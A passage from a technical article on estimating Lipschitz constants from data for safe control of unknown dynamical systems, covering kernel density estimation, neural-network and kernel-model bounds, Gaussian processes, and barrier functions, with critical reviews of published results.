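The last step discards the per-dimension constants. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, keeping only the larger constant doubles the bound for a displacement in the second coordinate. An engineer can stop after step 5 and use a separate constant for each coordinate without extra computation. We can also estimate the total variation constant from the derivative in step 4. For each current state, we integrate half the derivative's absolute value over the next states, then take the largest result.

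Zhang and Soudjani assume a finite set of control inputs and estimate a separate density for each, so their method gives no Lipschitz constant with respect to the input. Treating the input as an additional coordinate of the current state would give one, but it requires more data.

The search in step 4 is also difficult. With six states, the derivative is a function of twelve variables with many local maxima, and each evaluation sums over all n samples. If the search misses the highest maximum, the constant it returns is too small.

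### Choosing the bandwidth

Wide bumps flatten the density and make its slopes too small. For a linear scalar system x → ax + w with Gaussian noise of variance σ², smoothing has the same average effect as raising the noise variance to σ² + (1 + a²)h², except near the edges of the sampled region. Blurring the next state adds h², and blurring the current one adds a²h². In general, the error in the slope is about h²/2 times a sum of third derivatives of the density.

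Too few samples fall under each bump when the bumps are narrow. A pair of current and next states has 2d coordinates, so the number of samples near a given pair is proportional to nh^(2d). Differentiating a bump of width h also divides the random error by h. The variance of the estimated slope is therefore proportional to 1/(nh^(2d+2)).

The total error is smallest when the squared smoothing error, of order h⁴, is comparable to this variance. Setting h⁴ equal to 1/(nh^(2d+2)) gives a bandwidth of order n^(−1/(6+2d)) and an error of order n^(−1/(3+d)). Halving the error takes 2^(3+d) times as much data, which is 16 times in one dimension, 32 times in two and 512 times in six. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as much data in any dimension.

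The derivation requires bounds on the density, its second derivatives, and the third derivatives taken once in a current-state coordinate and twice in any current-state or next-state coordinate. Gaussian and Cauchy noise with smooth dynamics can meet these conditions. Uniform noise fails them because its density jumps. Laplace noise, which Zhang and Soudjani mention as a possibility for their running example, fails them because its density has a corner at the peak.

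Standard bandwidth rules are designed to estimate a density accurately, but estimating its slope accurately requires a wider bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues tested one such rule, Scott's formula, on a scalar system with Gaussian noise and 60,000 samples. The estimated density rose above 0.42 in many places, although the true peak is 0.399. With the bandwidth h = n^(−1/8), the estimate was smooth and peaked at about 0.381.

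The theory determines how fast h should shrink as n grows, but not its size in metres or metres per second. Both papers use h = n^(−1/(6+2d)) in their examples, where the noise has a standard deviation of roughly one half to one. For the cart's speed, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second, the same rule with 100,000 samples gives h = 0.24, almost five times that standard deviation. Smoothing would then reduce the estimated constant from 97 to about 2. Dividing the speed by a rough estimate of the noise's standard deviation before applying the rule avoids this.

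### The experiments

The first experiment uses the scalar system with a = 0.5 and two-peaked Gaussian noise. The true constant is 0.0968. The algorithm averages 20 repetitions, and Zhang and Soudjani add and subtract their error bound to get an interval around that average.

| Samples per repetition | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.022 to 0.175 | 0.153 |
| 60,000 | 0.050 to 0.147 | 0.097 |
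| 100,000 | 0.057 to 0.142 | 0.085 |

The width shrinks by a factor of 1.80 from the first row to the last, close to the predicted 10^(1/4) = 1.78. This agreement does not test the theory, because the width is computed from the theoretical formula. The upper end, which a guarantee would use, is still 47 per cent above the true constant at 100,000 samples. Bringing it to within 10 per cent would take about 37 million samples per repetition.

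The estimates lie at the midpoints of the intervals and are only 2 to 3 per cent too high. This accuracy is partly luck, because smoothing alone would lower the constant to 0.086 with 10,000 samples and to 0.090 with 100,000, but random bumps in the estimated slope raise its maximum by a similar amount. Averaging the repetitions does not remove this upward error, because the bumps raise the maximum in every repetition. Twenty runs of 100,000 samples also need two million transitions, and by the same formula, a single run with all two million would have an interval only 0.040 wide.

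The second experiment uses Cauchy noise with scale 1 and a = 2, so the true constant is 0.4135. Zhang and Soudjani ran the algorithm 100 times at each of several sample sizes from 10,000 to 130,000. The theoretical interval narrowed as the sample size increased, and it contained the whole range of estimates they report.

In the third experiment, the two-dimensional Gaussian system, the estimates approach the true constant of 0.1931 as the data grow. A harder two-dimensional test by Zhang and colleagues shows how slow this convergence can be. The noise has variance 0.2 in each coordinate, the noise-free map leaves the state unchanged, and the true constant over a small region is 1.04. The last column below gives the exact constant of the same system with noise variance 0.2 + 2h², the value to which smoothing should raise the variance.

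| Samples | Estimate | Interval | Constant predicted from smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.563 | 0 to 1.428 | 0.560 |
| 50 million | 0.691 | 0.143 to 1.238 | 0.689 |
| 100 million | 0.724 | 0.247 to 1.200 | 0.724 |

Smoothing causes almost all of the shortfall. Even with 100 million samples, the estimate is 30 per cent too low because the algorithm in effect measures a system with more noise than the real one. An engineer who used the estimate without the error bound would make the same unsafe mistake as one who overestimates the noise.

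### Whether the upper end is a guarantee

The intervals contain the true constant in every case above, but the theory behind them is asymptotic. It drops terms that become negligible as n grows and does not bound them for any given n.

The proof by Zhang and colleagues also underestimates the effect of taking a maximum over many noisy slopes. It uses an approximation that is accurate only when a free parameter t is small, then discards a term log(n)/t as if t could be arbitrarily large. The newer confidence bound treats the maximum more carefully by controlling the error at a finite set of points covering the domain and assuming that the error is Lipschitz between them. The number of points adds a term of order log n to a parameter that equals ln 200 = 5.3 for 99 per cent confidence. This term can matter, since log n is 11.5 at 100,000 samples. However, the verification procedure of Zhang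 and Soudjani still computes its upper bound from the average-error theorem, which does not include the term.

That theorem, as printed, also omits the third derivative with respect to a single state coordinate, although their confidence bound includes it. Smoothing in that coordinate does cause an error of this form, so an engineer should add the missing term.

A larger difficulty is that the error bound requires limits on the third derivatives of a density that is supposed to be unknown. Zhang and colleagues reply that rough limits are enough and that such requirements are common, since the error of polynomial interpolation also depends on a higher derivative. Zhang and Soudjani suggest that estimates of the third derivatives could give a more precise bound, once someone proves how accurate those estimates are. The comparison with interpolation is fair, and the second-derivative bound M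 played the same role for recorded slopes. But M often comes from physical knowledge, and few engineers have intuition about the third derivative of a probability density.

The experiments do not show how well rough limits on the third derivatives would work. For the Cauchy system, Zhang and Soudjani supply limits of 12 for the mixed third derivative and 3 for the third derivative in the state alone. The true maxima are 3.0 and 11.9 respectively, so the supplied limits are the true values rounded up and swapped. With both terms included, the formula gives an error bound of about 0.40 at 130,000 samples, nearly as large as the constant itself. Limits ten times as large would raise the error bound to about 4.

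An engineer who can justify such limits may not need the samples. For additive Gaussian noise, the third derivatives grow as 1/σ⁴ as σ shrinks, so limiting them requires a lower bound on σ. That lower bound and a bound on the slope of the transition map give the density constant in closed form. The limits also bound the constant when the noise distribution is unknown. If a function on the whole line stays between 0 and C_f and its third derivative stays between −C and C, Kolmogorov's inequality limits its slope to 1.04·(C_f/2)^(2/3)·C^(1/3). The two-peaked example uses C_f = 1 and C = 0.5, which gives a proven bound of 0.52 without any data. Running the algorithm with 100,000 samples per repetition gives a smaller bound, 0.142, but it is guaranteed only asymptotically.

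The algorithm also needs a sampler that can start the system from any state in the region. This is easy with a simulator, but a real machine may be slow to reset, and some states may be dangerous. Zhang and Soudjani say that similar results hold when the states are not uniformly distributed. The variance at a state is inversely proportional to how densely the data cover it, so a state visited a tenth as often needs about ten times as much data overall for the same variance. The proofs also assume independent samples, which an ordinary log does not provide.

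Sampling only inside the region causes an error at its edges, where all the nearby samples lie on one side and moving the current state changes their weights less than it should. At the edge of an interval, the estimated slope is about 36 per cent of the true one. Drawing states from a region a few bandwidths larger corrects this, if the system can safely start there.

### Using what is known about the noise

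Gaussian process regression, a common alternative for unknown systems, estimates a function from noisy values and quantifies the uncertainty at each point. Zhang and Soudjani point out that the methods closest to theirs assume that noise is added to the output of the transition map. One of these methods also requires bounded noise, and another requires noise with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian. Cauchy noise satisfies neither condition. Zhang and Soudjani add that the method for bounded noise does not provide an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the transition density.

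Kernel density estimation avoids these assumptions, which is its main advantage. However, all three estimation experiments use additive noise, so the results cover heavy-tailed and multi-peaked noise but not noise that varies with the state.

When the noise is additive, ignoring this wastes data. An engineer with an accurate transition map can subtract its predictions from the recorded next states and use all the differences to estimate one noise density. The formula for additive noise then bounds the Lipschitz constant of the transition density.

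Noise that is independent across coordinates also helps, even if it is not additive. Zhang and colleagues note that the transition density is then a product of one factor per next-state coordinate, and that the algorithm can estimate each factor's constant separately. By the product rule, the constant of the whole density is at most the sum of each factor's constant times the peak heights of all the others. To halve the error, the data must grow by the following multiples, which come from balancing the smoothing error against the variance in each case.

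| What the engineer knows | 1 state | 2 states | 6 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the structure | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| Independent noise | 16 | 23 | 91 |
| Additive noise and the map | 11 | 16 | 64 |
| Additive, independent noise and the map | 11 | 11 | 11 |

With independent noise, knowing which states affect each factor further reduces the amount of data needed. The lunar lander's next horizontal speed depends only on its current horizontal speed and tilt, so with suitable noise, estimating its factor would take 23 times as much data instead of 91 times.

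Zhang and colleagues used this decomposition on a seven-dimensional model of a BMW 320i. With 100 million samples, the intervals for three of the factors ran from zero to 0.80, 0.75 and 0.73, while the true values were 0.43, 0.31 and 0.31. Only the steering angle varied, while the other six current states and the next state stayed fixed, so these results do not test the search for a maximum over the whole region.

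## Constants for learned models

Engineers often fit a neural network or another flexible function to recorded transitions and then plan with the fitted model. They have the model's formula, so they can often prove an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, but that bound may not hold for the machine itself. For example, a model that predicts zero rate of change everywhere has Lipschitz constant 0, whatever machine it is supposed to describe.

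Let f be the true transition map, g the learned one and e = f − g the model error. By the triangle inequality,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ + ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ (L_g + L_e)‖x − x′‖.

The true system equals the learned model plus the model error, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of their constants. A guarantee about the system therefore needs a bound on the error as well as the model's constant, L_g. A small error can still have a large constant. For example, 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, but its slope reaches 10. If the engineer knows only that the error is at most ε in magnitude everywhere, the system's output can change by at most L_g‖x − x′‖ + 2ε between inputs x and x′. This bound is enough for a safety check whose margin is well above 2ε.

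### Neural networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to every entry. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it never increases the difference between two inputs. The Lipschitz constant of a layer with ReLU is therefore at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the product of these values over all layers is a valid Lipschitz constant for the network.

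This product can be much too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. For example, suppose a network's first weight matrix is diag(2, 0.5) and its second is diag(0.5, 2), with ReLU between them. Each matrix has a largest singular value of 2, so the product is 4. But the second matrix undoes the scaling of the first, so the network only applies ReLU to its input, and its true constant is 1. With four such pairs in a row, the product is 256 and the true constant is still 1.

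LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues published in 2019, accounts for this cancellation. For two inputs that differ by d, let vₖ be the difference at neuron k (one entry of a layer) before ReLU, and zₖ the difference after it. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so zₖ lies between 0 and vₖ, and zₖ(vₖ − zₖ) is never negative. For any weights tₖ ≥ 0 and a final weight matrix W, this gives

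‖Wz‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² + 2 Σₖ tₖzₖ(vₖ − zₖ).

If the right-hand side never exceeds L²‖d‖², L is a valid Lipschitz constant. LipSDP finds the weights that give the smallest L by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. In the example, the weights 0.25 and 4 give L = 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

The matrix in this program has a row for every neuron, so the program is hard to solve for large networks. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) report in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* that LipSDP could not scale to their networks, the largest of which have a hidden layer of 4,000 neurons.

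A bound over a small box of states is often easier to compute and can be tighter. Interval arithmetic gives the range of every neuron's input over the box. The derivative of the neuron's ReLU is 1 if that range is entirely positive, 0 if it is entirely negative, and anything from 0 to 1 otherwise. Multiplying these derivative ranges by the weight matrices bounds each entry of the network's Jacobian, which gives a sensitivity matrix.

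Consider the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Over all inputs, its sensitivities to x₁ and x₂ are at most 1 and 2, respectively. If x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1, both neurons are on, so y = 2x₂ and the sensitivities are 0 and 2. If we swap the two ranges, only the first neuron is on, and both sensitivities are 1.

In deeper networks, the ranges from interval arithmetic become too wide, for the same reason as with the lander's equations. In the first box, each ReLU output is between 1 and 4, so interval arithmetic places y between −3 and 3. Linear propagation instead bounds each neuron from above and below by linear functions of the inputs, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and y lies between −2 and 2. Tighter ranges leave fewer neurons undecided in the next layer.

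### Networks with a preset constant

An engineer can also fix a bound on the network's constant before training. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use layers of the form

h → √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bh + b),

where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and σ is an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. Every such layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With A = B = I/√2, Ψ = diag(0.5, 2) and b = 0, the layer is exactly the two-matrix example above, so stretching that later cancels does not count against the limit. A formula called the Cayley transform turns any two matrices of the right size into a valid A and B, which lets ordinary training methods work without constraints. Scaling the input and the output then sets the constant of the whole network to at most a chosen γ.

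To choose γ, Wei and colleagues first estimate the system's constant K by finite differences on the data, assuming the samples are dense enough. They recommend a γ at least comparable to K, because the network fitted poorly when γ was much smaller. Between two states a distance s apart, the network's output can change by at most γs. If the true map changes by Ks between them, the network's error is at least (K − γ)s/2 at one of the two states.

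The estimated Lipschitz constant for a linear system was 2.01, which is correct. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, the estimate was 1.65, but differentiating the equations over the stated region gives 1.26. Measurement noise probably inflated the estimated slopes. The experiments used γ = 2.01 for the linear system and γ = 4.02 for the oscillator.

A learned model can predict accurately and still have a large certified constant. On the linear system, ordinary networks had almost the same mean squared test error as the preset ones (0.00541 against 0.00540), but their LipSDP bounds averaged 18.9, nine times the system's constant.

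Wei and colleagues also bound the model error. If a state lies within r of a data point, the error there is at most

(K + γ)r + (difference between network and recorded rate at the data point) + c,

where c bounds the error in the recorded rates. For the linear system, using cells with a half-width of 0.025, they report a bound of 0.51, compared with 2.36 for ordinary networks. The formula requires data near every state, a known c and a true upper bound on K. But they use the finite-difference estimate of K, and they set c to zero in the calculation. The rates come from noisy positions recorded 100 times a second. With their noise level of 0.01, differentiation alone would give the rates an error with a standard deviation of about 0.95, which they reduce by filtering the data first. The method also cannot supply the system's constant, because it needs K to bound the error.

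Their bound on the gap between the true and predicted trajectories is (a/γ)(e^(γt) − 1), where a bounds the model error. With a = 0.51 and γ = 2.01, the bound is 1.6 after one second and 13.9 after two, although the region is only 6 units wide. The true linear system has a logarithmic norm of −0.2 in the Euclidean norm, so its trajectories approach each other. Replacing γ with −0.2 lowers the one-second bound to 0.46 and keeps the bound below 2.55 at all times. For an unknown system, the engineer can instead try to bound the logarithmic norm of the learned model over the region.

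### The constant of the model error

K + γ is usually a loose bound on L_e, because the error of a good model can vary slowly even where the system and the model both change quickly. Knuth and colleagues therefore estimate L_e directly. In their quadrotor example, both the true map and the model leave the state unchanged when the inputs are zero. Each therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so K + γ is at least 2, while the estimate of L_e is 0.216.

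They assume deterministic dynamics and use a control-affine model. Let b be the largest distance from any point in a region to the nearest training point, where a point is a state together with an input, and let e_T be the largest model error at a training point. The error anywhere in the region is then at most

ε = L_e·b + e_T.

To estimate L_e, they use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima:

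1. Draw a batch of random pairs of points and record the largest slope of the model error among them.
2. Repeat this with many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the recorded maxima, and test the fit.
4. Return the estimated upper end plus a margin based on its standard error.

As the batches grow, the distribution of their maxima approaches one of three families. If it is the reverse Weibull family, the distribution's upper endpoint is the Lipschitz constant.

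The trusted domain is the set of states and inputs within a radius r of a training point where the model is reasonably accurate. Knuth and colleagues increase r until it exceeds ε, so any planned point within r − ε of an accurate training point is at least ε inside the domain. The method fails if the error's Lipschitz constant, L_e, reaches 1. The sum bound of 2 for the quadrotor would have ruled the method out, so estimating L_e directly is essential here.

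The planner builds a tree of trajectories inside the trusted domain. It keeps a step only if, for every state within ε of the plan, the model predicts that some allowed input would bring the system back to the next planned state. The true system then ends each step within ε of the plan, so the errors do not compound. This check requires at least as many inputs as states, which rules out the cart and the lunar lander. It also requires the Lipschitz constants of the model's drift and input matrix.

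| Test | Points for training | Points for estimating L_e | Estimate of L_e with margin | ε | Worst tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 6 states and 6 inputs | 9 million | 1 million | 0.216 | 0.134 | 0.011 |
| Arm with 7 joints, no obstacles | 2,475 | 275 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Arm with 7 joints, near a table | 15,266 | 1,696 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

All the tests were simulations. The quadrotor's worst error is the largest across 100 random pairs of start and goal. An ordinary planner that ignored the trusted domain had an average maximum tracking error of 10.6 on the same task. The quadrotor had no collisions in 500 runs among obstacles, and the arm had none in 20 runs near the table. The arm's worst error near the table was within 4 per cent of the bound, so ε was not always loose. The arm's collision check tested only random configurations around the plan, so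 it could not guarantee safety even with a correct ε.

Knuth and colleagues choose a confidence of 0.975 for each of three constants, which gives 0.975³, or about 93 per cent, for the whole guarantee if the estimates are independent. If all three constants are large enough, safety holds for every plan and for all time. But the 0.975 confidence is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The 275 points for the arm form at most 137 independent pairs, which the method must divide into batches.

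The goodness-of-fit test also cannot detect steep behaviour that the samples missed. The quadrotor's states and inputs have twelve coordinates. A box a quarter as wide as the sampled region in each coordinate fills one part in 17 million of the region's volume, so a million uniform samples have a 94 per cent chance of all missing it. Noise inflates the measured slopes, so the method needs a correction before engineers can use it on noisy data.

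An engineer can rely less on statistics by proving bounds for the known parts. In the quadrotor and arm models, the drift is exactly the current state, so its constant is 1. The input matrix is a neural network, so interval or linear propagation can bound its constant. Only L_e then needs a statistical estimate.

### Kernel methods

Kernel methods give a bound on the system's own constant if the engineer can bound the size of the unknown function in a particular norm. They build functions as weighted sums f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), where k is the kernel. These sums and their limits form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and the norm of such a sum is

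‖f‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

As Fiedler explains in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023), this norm is a Lipschitz constant of f if we measure the distance between two states by

d(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

The value f(x) is the inner product of f with the kernel function centred at x. So f(x) − f(x′) is the inner product of f with the difference between the kernel functions centred at x and x′, and d(x, x′) is the norm of that difference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·d(x, x′).

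For the Gaussian kernel σ_f² exp(−s²/(2ℓ²)), where s is the Euclidean distance between the states and ℓ is the length scale,

d² = 2σ_f²(1 − exp(−s²/(2ℓ²))) ≤ σ_f²s²/ℓ²,

because 1 − e^(−a) is at most a. If ‖f‖ ≤ B, the Lipschitz constant of f is therefore at most Bσ_f/ℓ. No smaller number works for every function with norm up to B. For other kernels the factor σ_f/ℓ changes, and *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (2026) gives an exact formula for a class of kernels defined by integrals.

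The same derivation gives per-dimension constants. If the kernel has a separate length scale ℓⱼ for each coordinate and output component i has norm at most Bᵢ, then entry (i, j) of the sensitivity matrix is Bᵢσ_f/ℓⱼ.

### A missing square root

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel-based Learning for Safe Control of Discrete-Time Unknown Systems under Incomplete Observations*, instead give √(2L_κ)·B as the Lipschitz constant, where L_κ is the Lipschitz constant of the kernel. They cite *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* by Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2020), but the proof there gives only

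|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B√(2L_κ)·√‖x − x′‖.

This bound scales with the square root of the distance, so it does not imply that a Lipschitz constant exists. Fiedler proves the same kind of bound for general kernels and notes that a Lipschitz kernel does not directly lead to Lipschitz functions. For example, the kernel exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ) is Lipschitz, but its RKHS on an interval around zero contains |x|^0.6, whose slope is unbounded near zero.

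For the Gaussian kernel, the correct constant is Bσ_f/ℓ, but the formula of Yang and colleagues gives 1.10·Bσ_f/√ℓ. Their value is too small whenever ℓ is below 0.82, by a factor of 2.9 at ℓ = 0.1. Whether it is too small therefore depends on the units, because a length scale of 5 metres is above this threshold, but the same length expressed as 0.005 kilometres is below it. The square-root bound of Hashimoto and colleagues is valid but loose over short distances. With ℓ = 1 and a distance of 0.01, it gives 0.11·Bσ_f, while the linear bound gives 0.01·Bσ_f.

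### Where the norm bound comes from

Engineers rarely know the norm bound B. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) assumes a known norm bound for every component of the dynamics, as well as a Lipschitz constant. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that a concrete norm bound is rarely available in practice, although the safety guarantees depend on it.

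Data give only a lower bound on the norm, as they do for the Lipschitz constant. Among functions in the RKHS that pass through the recorded values, the standard kernel interpolator has the smallest norm, so the true function's norm is at least as large. Some heuristics extrapolate from how the interpolator's norm grows with more data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replaces the assumed bound with an estimate designed to exceed the true norm with high probability. It also measures distances with d directly, so its algorithm does not need a separate Lipschitz constant.

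An engineer can check a proposed B against a known slope. Yang and colleagues use σ_f = 0.5, ℓ = 5 and B = 0.3 in their simulation, which limits the slope to 0.03. But the function they simulate includes the term 1/(1 + exp(x₂)), whose slope has magnitude 0.25 at x₂ = 0. Its norm must be at least 0.25 × 5/0.5 = 2.5, more than eight times the assumed bound.

For some functions no finite B exists. The Gaussian kernel's RKHS contains only analytic functions, which equal their power series near every point. The cart's drag term, 0.01·v·|v|, is not analytic at zero speed because its second derivative jumps there. The RKHS of a less smooth kernel, the Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, contains this function on a bounded range of speeds, and the same derivation gives a constant of √3·Bσ_f/ℓ.

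If B is correct and the data are exact, a kernel model also comes with a bound on L_e. The interpolator g and the error f − g are orthogonal in the RKHS, so ‖f − g‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖g‖². For the Gaussian kernel this gives

L_e ≤ (σ_f/ℓ)·√(B² − ‖g‖²).

If B = 2 and the interpolator has norm 1.9, the bound on L_e is 0.62·σ_f/ℓ, which is less than a third of the bound on the system's Lipschitz constant. If the interpolator's norm exceeds B, the assumed B is too small.

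### Gaussian processes

Gaussian process regression replaces the norm bound with a probability distribution over functions. Under this distribution, the unknown function's values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by the kernel. Conditioning on data narrows the distribution, and the resulting mean serves as the learned model.

The slopes of the random function are also Gaussian. For the Gaussian kernel, the slope at any one point has a standard deviation of σ_f/ℓ before any data arrive. A Lipschitz constant has to cover the largest slope over a whole region, which is usually several standard deviations. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, derive a constant that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a function of d variables with the Gaussian kernel, it is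 the Euclidean length of a vector whose entry for coordinate i is

√(2 ln(2d/δ))·σ_f/ℓᵢ + 12√(6d)·max(σ_f/ℓᵢ, √(rLᵢ)).

Here r is the diameter of the region, and Lᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the covariance kernel of the slope in coordinate i. The second term bounds the expected largest slope, and the first accounts for random variation around it.

The factor of 12√(6d) makes the result very loose. For one variable, δ = 0.01 and a region ten length scales wide, the formula gives 112·σ_f/ℓ. Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times a random curve crosses a level, lowers this to 3.6·σ_f/ℓ at the same confidence. Lederer and colleagues report that their constant was 10 to 100 times too large in a simulated example. This hardly affected their error bound, because they multiply the constant by a grid spacing that can be as small as they like, and they chose 10⁻⁸. An engineer who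 used the same constant to cover the gaps between real tests, or to predict over many steps, could not choose such a small multiplier.

Lederer and colleagues also warn against using the Lipschitz constant of the learned mean, which underestimates the constants of the functions that the data still allow. Before any data arrive, for example, the mean is usually zero everywhere, so its constant is 0.

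The probability 1 − δ refers to functions drawn from the assumed distribution, so a value of 99 per cent does not mean that the constant holds for 99 per cent of real machines. If the engineer chooses a length scale twice the correct one, typical slopes in the model are half as steep, and the constant can be too small even when the stated confidence is high. The cart's drag term is a poor match for the Gaussian kernel because functions drawn with that kernel are infinitely differentiable with probability 1, and the drag term is not.

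### What each method certifies

| Method | What it certifies | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Layer norms, LipSDP, or interval and linear propagation | An upper bound on the network's constant | Nothing about the network, but any use for the machine needs a separate bound on the error |
| Network with a preset constant | The network's constant, and an error bound near the data | The system's constant K and the accuracy of the recorded rates |
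| Statistical constant of the model error | An error bound in the trusted domain, with a confidence that is exact only for infinitely large batches | Deterministic dynamics, independent samples and no steep behaviour that the samples missed |
| RKHS norm bound | The system's constant and, with exact data, the error's constant | The kernel, its length scale and B |
| Gaussian process | The system's constant with probability 1 − δ | That the system is a typical draw from the assumed distribution |

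## Using the constants to keep a system safe in the worst case

A worst-case guarantee has to cover every behaviour that the data and the constants allow, however unlikely. All the methods below start by using a recorded transition and a Lipschitz constant to confine the system's behaviour at nearby states and inputs to a ball or a box. They differ in what they compute from these sets and in how long they guarantee the system stays safe.

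### From one record to its neighbourhood

Suppose a log contains a measured state x̃, the input ũ applied there and a measured rate of change ṽ. The measured state is within σₓ of the true one, the measured rate is within σᵥ of the true one, and disturbances such as gusts change the rate by at most w. Bajelani, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Direct Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Safe Set Computation under Measurement Noise*, derive a ball around ṽ that contains the rate at any other state x under the same input. With a term for a different input u, its radius is

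Lˣ(‖x − x̃‖ + σₓ) + Lᵘ‖u − ũ‖ + 2w + σᵥ.

The state error is inside the bracket because the true state during the recording may be σₓ further from x than the recorded state. The disturbance counts twice because a gust may have pushed one way during the recording and may push the other way now.

A sensitivity matrix gives a box instead. The half-width for component i is

Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ(|xⱼ − x̃ⱼ| + σₓⱼ) + Σₗ Lᵘᵢₗ|uₗ − ũₗ| + 2wᵢ + σᵥᵢ.

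If the log contains next states instead of rates, the formulas use one-step constants, w bounds the disturbance to the next state, and σₓ replaces σᵥ.

Suppose the cart without drag is in a state that differs from a recorded one by 1.2 metres in position and 0.5 metres per second in velocity. The error is up to 0.02 in each state coordinate and up to 0.05 in each component of the rate, and gusts change the acceleration by up to 0.1 in either direction. Under the same input, the box has half-widths of 0.5 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.57 for the rate of change of position and 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 for the acceleration. The scalar constant gives a ball of radius 1.60.

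Most sensors record states, not rates, so the engineer has to estimate the rate by dividing the difference between two measured states by the time Tₛ between them. If the state never changes faster than R, it moves by at most R·s in a time s, so its rate changes by at most LˣRs. Averaging this change over the interval gives an error of at most ½LˣRTₛ in the estimated rate. Measurement errors add at most 2σₓ/Tₛ. Bajelani and colleagues obtain the same two terms from a Taylor series by dropping the higher-order terms, but the argument above avoids that approximation. It also covers gusts that change during the interval, as long as the input stays constant.

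The sum of the two terms is smallest at Tₛ = 2√(σₓ/(LˣR)). In one simulation, Bajelani and colleagues use a system like the cart, with Lˣ = 1, R = 2.35 and errors of up to 0.02 in each coordinate, so σₓ = 0.028.

| Time between the two states | Allowance for motion | Allowance for noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.06 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 0.22 s | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.36 s | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
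| 0.80 s | 0.94 | 0.07 | 1.01 |

They tried 0.05, 0.36 and 0.8 seconds and found the largest safe set at 0.36, which they call the optimum. The formula gives 0.22 seconds with their constants, but the total is only slightly different at the two values. Even the best total is about half the largest acceleration the input can produce in this example, so noise of 2 centimetres can take away much of the controller's guaranteed authority.

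### How much data the neighbourhoods need

To cover a region 4 units wide in each coordinate at a spacing of 0.2, the engineer needs 20 values per coordinate. That is 400 points in two dimensions and 20⁶, or 64 million, in six. A state can be up to 0.14 from its nearest grid point in two dimensions and up to 0.24 in six. Reducing the six-dimensional distance to 0.14 takes 35 values per coordinate, or 1.8 billion points. These counts assume one input per state, and testing every combination of the lander's three thrusters off or fully on multiplies them by eight.

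Zeros in the sensitivity matrix reduce the number of records needed, because a displacement in a coordinate with no effect does not enlarge the box. If the engineer knows that three of the lander's equations only integrate other states, the remaining uncertainty depends on the tilt and the inputs. Covering a 4-radian range of tilts at the same spacing then takes 20 records per input combination instead of 64 million.

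### Barrier functions learned from samples

A barrier function can guarantee safety indefinitely. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues use a function W that is negative or zero on the safe set, and require W(next state) ≤ γ·W(current state), with a factor γ ≥ 0 chosen for each cell. Inside the safe set, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the next state and all later states are also safe. Outside the set, where the system may do anything, a large γ makes the condition easy to satisfy.

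W is linear within each cell, so its values at the corners determine it everywhere. The optimiser solves for these values, with the condition imposed at every corner as a hard constraint that includes a margin of b·L·c, where c is the cell's diameter. L is measured in the Euclidean norm, so the steepness bound b must bound the Euclidean norm of W's gradient.

Their method assumes exact data. With noise and disturbances, the formula for next states gives the margin

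b·(L(c + σₓ) + 2w + σₓ).

In two dimensions with a spacing of 0.2, the cell diameter is 0.283. For b = 1 and L = 1.05, the margin is 0.297 with exact data. State errors of 0.02 and disturbances of 0.01 raise it to 0.358.

At the edge of the safe set, where W = 0, the margin requires the next state to have a W of at most −0.297. W changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so some input has to move the system at least 0.297 units into the set in a single step. With a step of 0.1 seconds, that is about 3 units per second. If the system cannot move that fast, the method needs smaller cells or longer steps. Lengthening the cart's step from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds raises its state constant only from 1.05 to 1.28 and gives it five times as long to move inwards, but the engineer then has to check separately that the cart stays safe between steps.

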